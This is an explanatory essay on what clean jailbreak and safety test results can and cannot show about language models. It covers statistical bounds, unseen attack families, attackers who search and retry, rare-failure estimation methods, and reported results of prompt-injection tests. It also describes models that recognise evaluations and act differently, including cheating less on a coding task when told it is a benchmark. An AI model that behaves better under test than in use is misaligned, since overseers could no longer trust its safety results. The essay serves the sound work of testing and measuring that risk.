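FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July 2026. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology, so the change may have had little effect on the requests that FAR.AI used. But the July results don't show whether the new filter would have stopped the same variants.

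Safeguards can also change without an announcement. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, which began after researchers found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most models' scores stayed flat between early October and early November, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

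FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear, but it had not announced a second edition as of late September 2026. Gleave has also promised a section on models with public weights, which his team has always broken within a few hours.

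## What does a clean result say about attacks that were not tested?

A clean result bounds the failure rate only for prompts drawn the way the tester drew them, unless the tester assumes some link between those prompts and others. Kaur shows this with a model that fails only on one kind of prompt, which is rare in the test and common in use. Suppose the model always fails on that kind, which makes up 1 in 100,000 test prompts but 90% of real ones. A test of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of a clean result, and the tester would then report an upper bound of 0.1%. That bound is correct for the test distribution, but the model fails on 90% of prompts in use.

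Milder versions of this happen in practice. VentureBeat reports on Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the attack success rate there. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

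### Test prompts and ordinary conversations

Kaur also compared prompts from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. One method compared the words in each prompt, and the other used a neural network that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

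On two further measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries. Kaur concludes that they sample a narrow and partly redundant region of possible attacks. The distance between them doesn't fit well with the claim of redundancy, but it suggests that a clean result on one may not carry over to the other.

Requests for harmful help unsurprisingly look different from ordinary questions. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic and that the benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers send. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Kaur thinks building one should take priority over making the benchmarks bigger.

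### Correcting for a different mix of prompts

A simple link that does work is a limit on how much more common any type of prompt is in deployment than in the test. Let a_i be the share of test prompts that belong to type i, b_i the share of deployed prompts, and p_i the failure rate for that type, which must be the same in both settings. If b_i is never more than w times a_i, then

failure rate in deployment = Σ b_i p_i ≤ w × Σ a_i p_i ≤ 3w/n.

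The tester multiplies the usual bound by w. In the earlier example, ten hazards appear equally often on the list but one of them accounts for half of real use, so w is 5.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) proves this result for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors in an emergency. In its example, engineers run 3,000 simulated incidents of five kinds without a failure, and only six of the simulations, or 0.2%, cover the rarest kind. If that kind made up 10.2% of real incidents, w would be 51 and the bound would rise from 0.1% to 5.1%. The exact bound would be 4.0%, because six clean tests limit the failure rate for that kind to 39%, whereas the simple formula allows 50%.

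A few hundred well-chosen tests greatly reduce this problem. If any kind of incident might be ten percentage points more common than expected, 300 extra tests of the rarest kind lower the worst-case bound from 5.1% to about 0.23%, and the next rarest kind then determines the bound. Adding 300 tests of every kind brings the bound back to 0.1%.

For a safety test, the correction can also lower the bound. Perhaps only 1 in 1,000 deployed prompts resembles the test prompts, in the same mix, and the rest never cause failures. The bound for all deployed prompts is then a thousandth of the bound from the test. But the test provides no evidence that the rest never cause failures.

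Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often users will encounter them. A study of nine IBM software products found that about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. A tester could find many such faults and still learn little about what users experience. Most safety benchmarks are closer to fault-finding, so a tester needs separate evidence about real use to choose w.

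The correction fails completely for a type of prompt that isn't in the test, because that type's share of the test is zero and w is therefore infinite.

### How common are families that nobody has seen?

Statisticians call the total share of unseen categories the missing mass. The usual estimate, called Good–Turing, is the share of draws whose category appeared exactly once.

Suppose a tester draws 20 attacks at random from a log of real ones and sorts them into families. Three families appear 8, 5 and 3 times, and four others appear once each. The four families that appear once give an estimate of 4/20, so about one in five further attacks should come from a family that isn't in the sample.

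This works because removing an attack from the sample also removes its family only if that family appeared exactly once, which is true for 4 of the 20 attacks. The estimate therefore gives the chance that the last attack came from a family not found among the other 19. As an estimate for the next attack, it is too high on average, by at most 1/n.

A single estimate can still be too low. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses the method to estimate the chance that a software user encounters an undiscovered bug. In its simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, while the true chance averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples, so it is an upper bound only on average.

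*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any set of categories. At 95% confidence, the estimate from N independent draws is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/N)

of the true missing mass. For 3,000 draws, this is 9.3 percentage points. Even if every family in the sample appeared at least twice, this guarantee would allow unseen families to make up 9% of attacks.

If all deployed prompts from untested families might cause failures, the bound becomes 3w/n + U, where U is the share of deployed prompts that come from those families. With n = 3,000 clean prompts, w = 2 and U = 5%, the bound is 0.2% + 5% = 5.2%. Testing more prompts from known families reduces only the 0.2%.

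The estimate also depends on how the tester defines a family. If the four families that appeared once were all kinds of role-play, a tester who grouped them together would get an estimate of zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show the same effect with data from wearable motion sensors. Describing people's movements in more detail increased the number of distinct states from 14 to 78 and raised the share of states with too few observations. They point out that merging categories can only make coverage look better.

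Above all, the draws must be random, and those in a curated benchmark aren't. In a test with 100 prompts from each of 30 templates, no family appears only once, so the estimate is 0%. A list with one example of every published technique gives 100%. Both numbers reflect how someone chose the prompts. Logs of real attacks would be better, but one persistent user can fill them with near-copies, and they may leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

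### The largest unseen family

A missing mass of 5% could come from one fairly common attack family or from thousands of very rare ones. The common family is probably the more urgent problem, and a tester can bound its size separately.

The rule of three limits a missing family's share to 3/n only if the tester names the family in advance. A tester who looks for missing families afterwards will find the ones missing by luck. If there are 1,000 equally common families, about 50 will be missing from a sample of 3,000.

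When the number of families M is known, replacing 3/n with ln(M/0.05)/n corrects for this. Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, found a bound that doesn't need M. It works because the shares of all families add up to 100%, so no more than 1,000 families can each have a share of 0.1%. The bound is the smallest value, over all r ≥ 1, of

[q^(r−1) × (1 − q)^n / 0.05]^(1/r), where q = (r − 1)/(r − 1 + n).

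Painsky gives the example of 58 new cancer cases among young Māori women in New Zealand in one year, which covered 37 of the 75 types in a national report. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 5.2% on the share of cases from any one missing type, if that type was chosen in advance. A bound on each type's share that holds for all the missing types at once is 12.6% with the correction for 75 types and 8.9% with Painsky's formula. For 3,000 random attacks, the same formula gives a bound of 0.29%.

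An attack can also combine several techniques, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of techniques is unlimited, no useful bound can depend only on n and the confidence level. Their alternative bound also uses the average number of techniques per prompt, and is about 0.32% for 3,000 prompts that combine two techniques on average. These bounds limit how common each missing family or technique is, but not how often it works or how common all the missing ones are together.

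### Attackers who search

Attackers choose their prompts rather than drawing them at random. They can try many times, need only one success, and can reuse whatever works. The average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a determined attacker will succeed.

A clean test of 3,000 prompts gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Even if the true rate is a tenth of that, or 1 in 10,000, an attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

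That chance changes when prompts in the same family tend to fail together. In the next table, the average failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 1 family in 1,000 is vulnerable, and prompts in a vulnerable family fail 10% of the time.

| How the attacker spreads 10,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10,000 families, one attempt each | 63% |
| 1,000 families, 10 attempts each | 48% |
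| 100 families, 100 attempts each | 10% |
| One family | 0.1% |

Clustering protects the model against an attacker who keeps trying one method. But once someone finds the vulnerable family, each further attempt from that family has a 10% chance of success, a thousand times the average. If they publish it, many other attackers will start with that family. The search therefore shifts the distribution of prompts toward it, which makes w large.

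Measured success rates also rise more slowly over repeated attempts than they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. With independent attempts, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The gap is in line with the power laws for repeated jailbreak attempts, but 63% is still high for an attack that fails 95% of the time on its first try.

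If attackers stay within the tested families, the worst case is that they all use the weakest one. For 30 equally tested templates, w is then 30, and 3,000 clean prompts give a bound of 3%, the same as applying the rule of three to the 100 prompts in that template. The bound assumes that outcomes within the template are independent, but it holds even if the attackers know which template is weakest.

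This reverses the earlier advice to use many families with few prompts in each. With one prompt in each of 3,000 families, a clean result bounds the average failure rate at 0.1%. But the model could fail 95% of the time in one family and still have a 5% chance of a clean result. A tester therefore must decide whether to bound the average rate across a population of attacks or the worst rate among known ones.

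Neither bound covers an attacker with better methods. On two models, FAR.AI's expert succeeded 12 to 26 times as often as random search, so the expert must have used some types of variant at least that many times as often as they appeared in the random sample. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts. The rule of three would bound the failure rate at 0.05%, but Willison notes that the failed attempts are no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker.

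A tester can include the attacker's search in the distribution being sampled. *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines several ways of generating whole conversations. In one, a simulated attacker chooses each query based on the model's last answer. Each conversation counts as one independent draw, so the usual binomial bounds apply. The bounds cover only that simulated attacker, so a more skilful one would need a new test.

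### Models that recognise a test

All of these corrections assume that the model responds to a prompt the same way in a test as in use. That assumption has become harder to defend. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

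Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for this reason. According to the system card, quoted by Willison (2025), the suite contained many similar variants of three scenarios, and in many runs of all three the model wrote that it was being tested. A further problem with using variants of a few originals is that a model that recognises one may recognise them all.

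Jailbreak tests may be especially easy to recognise. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety evaluations as in real traffic, except in the jailbreak evaluation. The report also warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

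Evidence on those effects is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models, 24 of which could tell tests from other prompts better than chance. Changing the framing of HarmBench requests had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons and raised compliance by up to 30 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results at the usual 5% level.

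A newer model showed a larger change on a different behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a quick experiment on a coding task that tempts models to cheat. The author added one line telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative.

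Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did make one, and a wrong description lowered its score. A clean result is most doubtful when the model correctly guesses that the test checks for harmful answers.

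Suppose a model independently recognises each harmful test prompt as a test with probability t, always refuses when it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. The failure rate in use is then at most 3/(n(1 − t)), the same formula as for a grader that misses a share t of harmful outputs. Reliable values of t are hard to find. The closest figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is 43%, the share of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice. Using 43% for t would raise the bound from 3/n to 5.3/n. But the audits weren't jailbreak tests, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

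Recognition is worse if it covers the whole test at once. If r is the chance that the model recognises the test and refuses everything in it, then

P(K = 0) = r + (1 − r)(1 − p)^n,

where p is now the failure rate in use. This can't fall below r, however many prompts the tester sends. With r = 3%, the upper bound is 3.9/n, only slightly above the usual figure. With r = 10%, even a model that fails on every prompt in use has a 10% chance of a clean result, so the test can't reject any failure rate at 95% confidence.

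The evidence from such a test is also limited. With r = 10%, a clean result can multiply the odds that the model is safe by at most ten, whether n is 3,000 or 3 million. Kaur makes a similar argument about a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. Every answer then depends on that one decision, so all the answers together can't provide more evidence about the model's safety than the decision does.

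Multiplying by w doesn't help either, because w corrects only for how common each type of prompt is. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes a system that answers only when it is confident enough. When the mix of requests changed, the system's precision fell to 75%. Reweighting the data restored it to 94%, though the system then answered fewer requests. When the same requests began to have different outcomes, the weights contained no information about the change. The same problem arises when a model refuses a prompt in a test but answers it in use, because the failure rates can differ even if the prompts match perfectly.

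## Can a rare failure rate be estimated without waiting for a failure?

A tester can sometimes estimate a rare failure rate without seeing a failure, because a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, including harmful answers it doesn't give. These probabilities can be used to estimate far lower rates than counting failures can. But the estimates aren't upper bounds, and they can badly mislead a tester when the model behaves differently on an untested family of prompts than on the tested ones.

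### The cost of counting

Engineers who certify aircraft software found decades ago that very low failure rates take too long to measure by counting failures. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would require about three times as much testing, with no failures.

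Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help much. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing six bugs from a program cut its failure rate per input to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an observer with no prior beliefs, the chance that a program runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

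t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to be 50% confident of a million more without failure must essentially believe before the test starts that the program will run that long.

Bounding a language model's failure rate at 1 in a billion would take three billion clean prompts. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, so this is less impractical than a million years of flight, but a grader with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would leave people three million flagged answers to check. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers have also made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible, so the doubt is now whether the program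 that judges the results can be trusted. They also say they never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

Several newer methods try to get more from each prompt than a yes or no.

| Method | What the result covers | Kind of result | Does it need a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | A population of prompts | Upper bound | No |
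| Extreme-value forecasting | A population of prompts | Estimate | No |
| Importance sampling with an altered model | One prompt | Estimate | Yes, but the altered model can supply it |
| Guided search of possible answers | One prompt | Lower bound | Yes, but the search can find it |
| Adaptive sampling of prompts | Prompts built from one template | Estimate with a confidence interval | Yes |

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

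Suppose a model refuses two prompts in a test, but would answer the first harmfully 1 time in 100 and the second 1 time in a billion. Counting harmful outputs gives zero for both. Jones and colleagues instead measure this probability, p, for each prompt, and use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a large deployment.

They convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, extreme-value theory (the study of the largest values in a sample) predicts that the highest scores follow a straight line:

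ln(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The line implies that −ln p for the riskiest prompts shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in rarity, it reaches 4.5 and then about 3.4. The tester can therefore forecast, without having seen a harmful answer, that the riskiest prompt will have a p of about 1 in 32,000 in a deployment of 10,000 prompts, and about 1 in 2,400 in a deployment of 100,000.

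The main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. To save computation, the researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be much lower than the probability that the model gives any harmful answer at all. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50.

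The estimates were too low 34% of the time, so a developer shouldn't use them as 95% upper bounds. A simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution to all the prompts gave estimates that were too low 72% of the time.

The method replaces the assumption of independent yes-or-no outcomes with two others, that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the line continues beyond the tested prompts. Clustering can break the second assumption even when the first holds. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 belongs to a family that fails half the time. A test of 1,000 independent prompts has a 90% chance of missing this family. If it does, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts could still be 1 in 2,400. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would include about ten from the family, and about five of them would fail.

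Using only a few templates makes this worse, because the ten highest scores could all come from one template. The line would then describe how risk varies within that template, not across the population.

### Sampling from a riskier model

Jones and colleagues measured a fixed sentence because estimating the chance of any harmful answer by repeated sampling is expensive. Importance sampling can make it cheaper. The tester samples answers from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, then gives each one a weight to correct for this. For k answers x₁, …, x_k to the same prompt, the estimate is

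(1/k) × Σ [P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)] × J(xᵢ),

where P is the original model's probability of the answer, Q is the altered model's, and J is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a prompt has two possible harmful answers, A and B.

| | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |
| Answer B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 |
| Either | 0.0001 | 0.5 | |

There is a 95% chance that none of 500 answers from the original model is harmful. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000, which is the true rate. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take five million answers.

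Now suppose the altered model is poorly chosen and hardly ever gives answer B, the more likely of the two answers under the original model.

| | Original model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.00002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| Answer B | 0.00008 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |

With 500 samples, there is a 95% chance that B never appears. The estimate is then about 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true rate. Its apparent standard error is still 4.5%, and the tester cannot tell from the 500 answers that B is missing. In the rare test where B appears once, the estimate is about 16 times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests equals the true rate, but a tester runs only one test.

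*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) applied the method to five small open-weight models, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Many requests had a small chance of causing a failure on these models. For example, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but 74% of requests produced at least one failure in 10,000 sampled answers.

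To choose the altered model, the researchers tried a range of settings on a tenth of the requests and kept the one expected to give the most precise estimates. They also blended in some of the original model so that every answer stays possible, although 500 samples may still miss a given answer. Estimates from 1,000 of the altered model's samples mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

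That comparison left out requests with no failures in 10,000 ordinary answers. For those requests, an ordinary test shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, so it can't confirm an estimate such as 1 in a billion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so most outside testers couldn't use it on a commercial model.

Each estimate covers one prompt, and a slight change of wording can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated failure rate on one request was 5 in a trillion, but on one of 25 rewordings it was 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated rate was zero on the same request and 14% on one rewording.

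To get from single prompts to a population, they estimate the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure rate above a threshold τ:

1 − F(τ)^n,

where F(τ) is the share of prompts with a rate of τ or less. If the tester simply uses the share observed in the test, and no tested prompt exceeds τ, the formula gives a chance of zero for any n. This is the problem of the clean result again, and fitting a curve to the tail avoids it only by adding an assumption.

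The formula's predictions were accurate when the researchers used 30% of the reworded requests to predict results for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had some rewordings in both groups. The experiment therefore tested the method on new wordings of familiar requests, not on new requests.

### Events rarer than 1 in 100,000

Work on estimating such low probabilities in language models started with a simpler problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) would be a particular rare one across a fixed distribution of input texts. The most likely token is always the same for a given input, so the estimate describes how often the rare token occurs across inputs, not how answers to one input vary.

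"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a particular rare token. One uses importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. The other splits the model's internal activations on each input into two parts, then combines each first part with every second part, so that n inputs provide n² artificial cases. Importance sampling had the lower average error.

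*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out weaknesses in both methods. For the rarest tokens, the search often finds no suitable input and returns an estimate of zero. The n² method assumes the two parts are independent, which may not be true, and tends to overestimate rare probabilities. The original comparison also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know.

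Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. The algorithm scores each set of activations by how close it is to producing the token, discards those below a threshold, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. It then raises the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of nine thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or 1 in a billion, even though no step required observing an event rarer than 1 in 10.

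They tested the method on three models, with one, two and four layers, and on tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the n² method on two of the models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the n² method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety tester may well prefer that tendency, but it doesn't guarantee that a given estimate is at least as high as the true rate.

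Splitting replaces the assumption of independence with a fitted model of how the activations vary, and the estimate is only as accurate as that fit. The estimate could also leave out a cluster of failures, because if two separate kinds of input produce the token, the inputs that survive the early rounds may all be of one kind.

### A lower bound that holds with certainty

Nazeri and colleagues combine the Clopper–Pearson upper limit for a single prompt with a lower bound that doesn't depend on chance. They treat the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. If three successive tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0.5 complete a harmful text, the model produces that text 1 time in 100,000, so its failure rate on the prompt must be at least that high. Finding other harmful branches can only raise the bound.

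The tree is too large to search completely, so the algorithm uses the model's internal activations to decide which branches to extend first. Poor guidance lowers the bound but does not invalidate it. The bound does require that a partial answer judged harmful stays harmful whatever follows.

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers from Llama 3.2 3B to one of the test prompts. At a temperature of 0.8, about 73 clean answers put the upper limit on the failure rate at 4.9%. The search found harmful branches with a total probability of about 6 in 10 million, so the failure rate is not zero, but this lower limit is about 80,000 times smaller than the upper limit. On Phi-4, the same budget gave an upper limit of about 26% and a lower limit of at most 3 in 100 trillion. Both tests graded answers using a list of forbidden words, so the limits apply to answers that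 contain those words, whether or not those answers would help anyone.

Clustering can't invalidate the lower bound, because the bound concerns one prompt and counts only harmful text that the search found. The bound is much weaker for a population of prompts. If the Llama prompt were one of 3,000 equally common prompts, the lower bound on the overall failure rate would be only 2 in 10 billion.

In practice, the search also doesn't lower the upper limit. Finding harmless answers with a total probability of 60% would prove that the failure rate is at most 40%, but each long answer is so improbable that the search would have to find an enormous number of them.

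### When clustering helps

Clustering helps a tester who has found a cluster and wants to measure it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, studied mathematics questions generated from templates by changing the names and numbers, with about 100,000 versions per template. They counted a failure when the majority vote over several answers was wrong. On one template, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from questions containing the fraction 2/7.

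The method uses importance sampling, changing the prompts instead of the model. It starts by drawing every name and number with equal probability, then raises the probability of values that appear in failures. After ten rounds, it estimates the failure rate from the resulting sample, giving less weight to the questions it has made more common.

In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer questions than uniform sampling to get an equally narrow 99% interval. No other combination of model, template and number of votes reached a factor of 18, and a few gained nothing. The method could still distinguish between models that all look nearly perfect. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of questions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

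The reported gains come only from settings where the interval contained the reference failure rate in 98% to 100% of repeated trials. A tester who doesn't already know the failure rate can't select settings this way.

If no question produces a failure, the method has no basis for adjusting its sampling and keeps sampling uniformly. For combinations with no failures in a million questions, Kim and colleagues use the exact interval instead, which has an upper limit of 5.3 in a million.

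The method can also concentrate on one cluster and miss another. To give every question some chance of being drawn, the researchers take a fixed share of the final sample, such as 10%, from the uniform distribution. Suppose the learning rounds missed a cluster that makes up 1 in 100,000 questions, and the model fails on every question in it. A uniform sample of 100,000 would have a 63% chance of including a question from that cluster, but a sample of the same size with a 10% uniform share might have only a 10% chance. The tester would then probably miss the cluster and report a narrow interval that doesn't account for its failures.

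### How many families the tail can speak for

A tester could combine these methods by estimating each prompt's failure rate with importance sampling and then extrapolating the tail. Suppose this gives a failure rate of 1 in a million for 30 randomly drawn jailbreak families, all 30 fit the same curve, and the tester would have noticed any that didn't.

The rule of three now applies to the families. With no exceptions among the 30 tested, up to 9.5% of families in the population could still behave differently, and the fitted curve does not limit how often those families fail. They could fail every time, so the upper bound on the population's failure rate is still about 9.5%, and only testing more families can lower it.

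Measuring probabilities makes it more practical to test many families. If a tester sends one prompt from each of 3,000 families and only counts failures, the tester will usually miss a family that fails 10% of the time. If the tester can measure each prompt's failure rate accurately, the tester can detect that family even when the model refuses. But the rewording experiment shows that a single prompt's failure rate can be far from typical for its family. A tester would probably need several prompts per family to tell a resistant family from a vulnerable one whose first prompt happened to be worded in a way that rarely fails.
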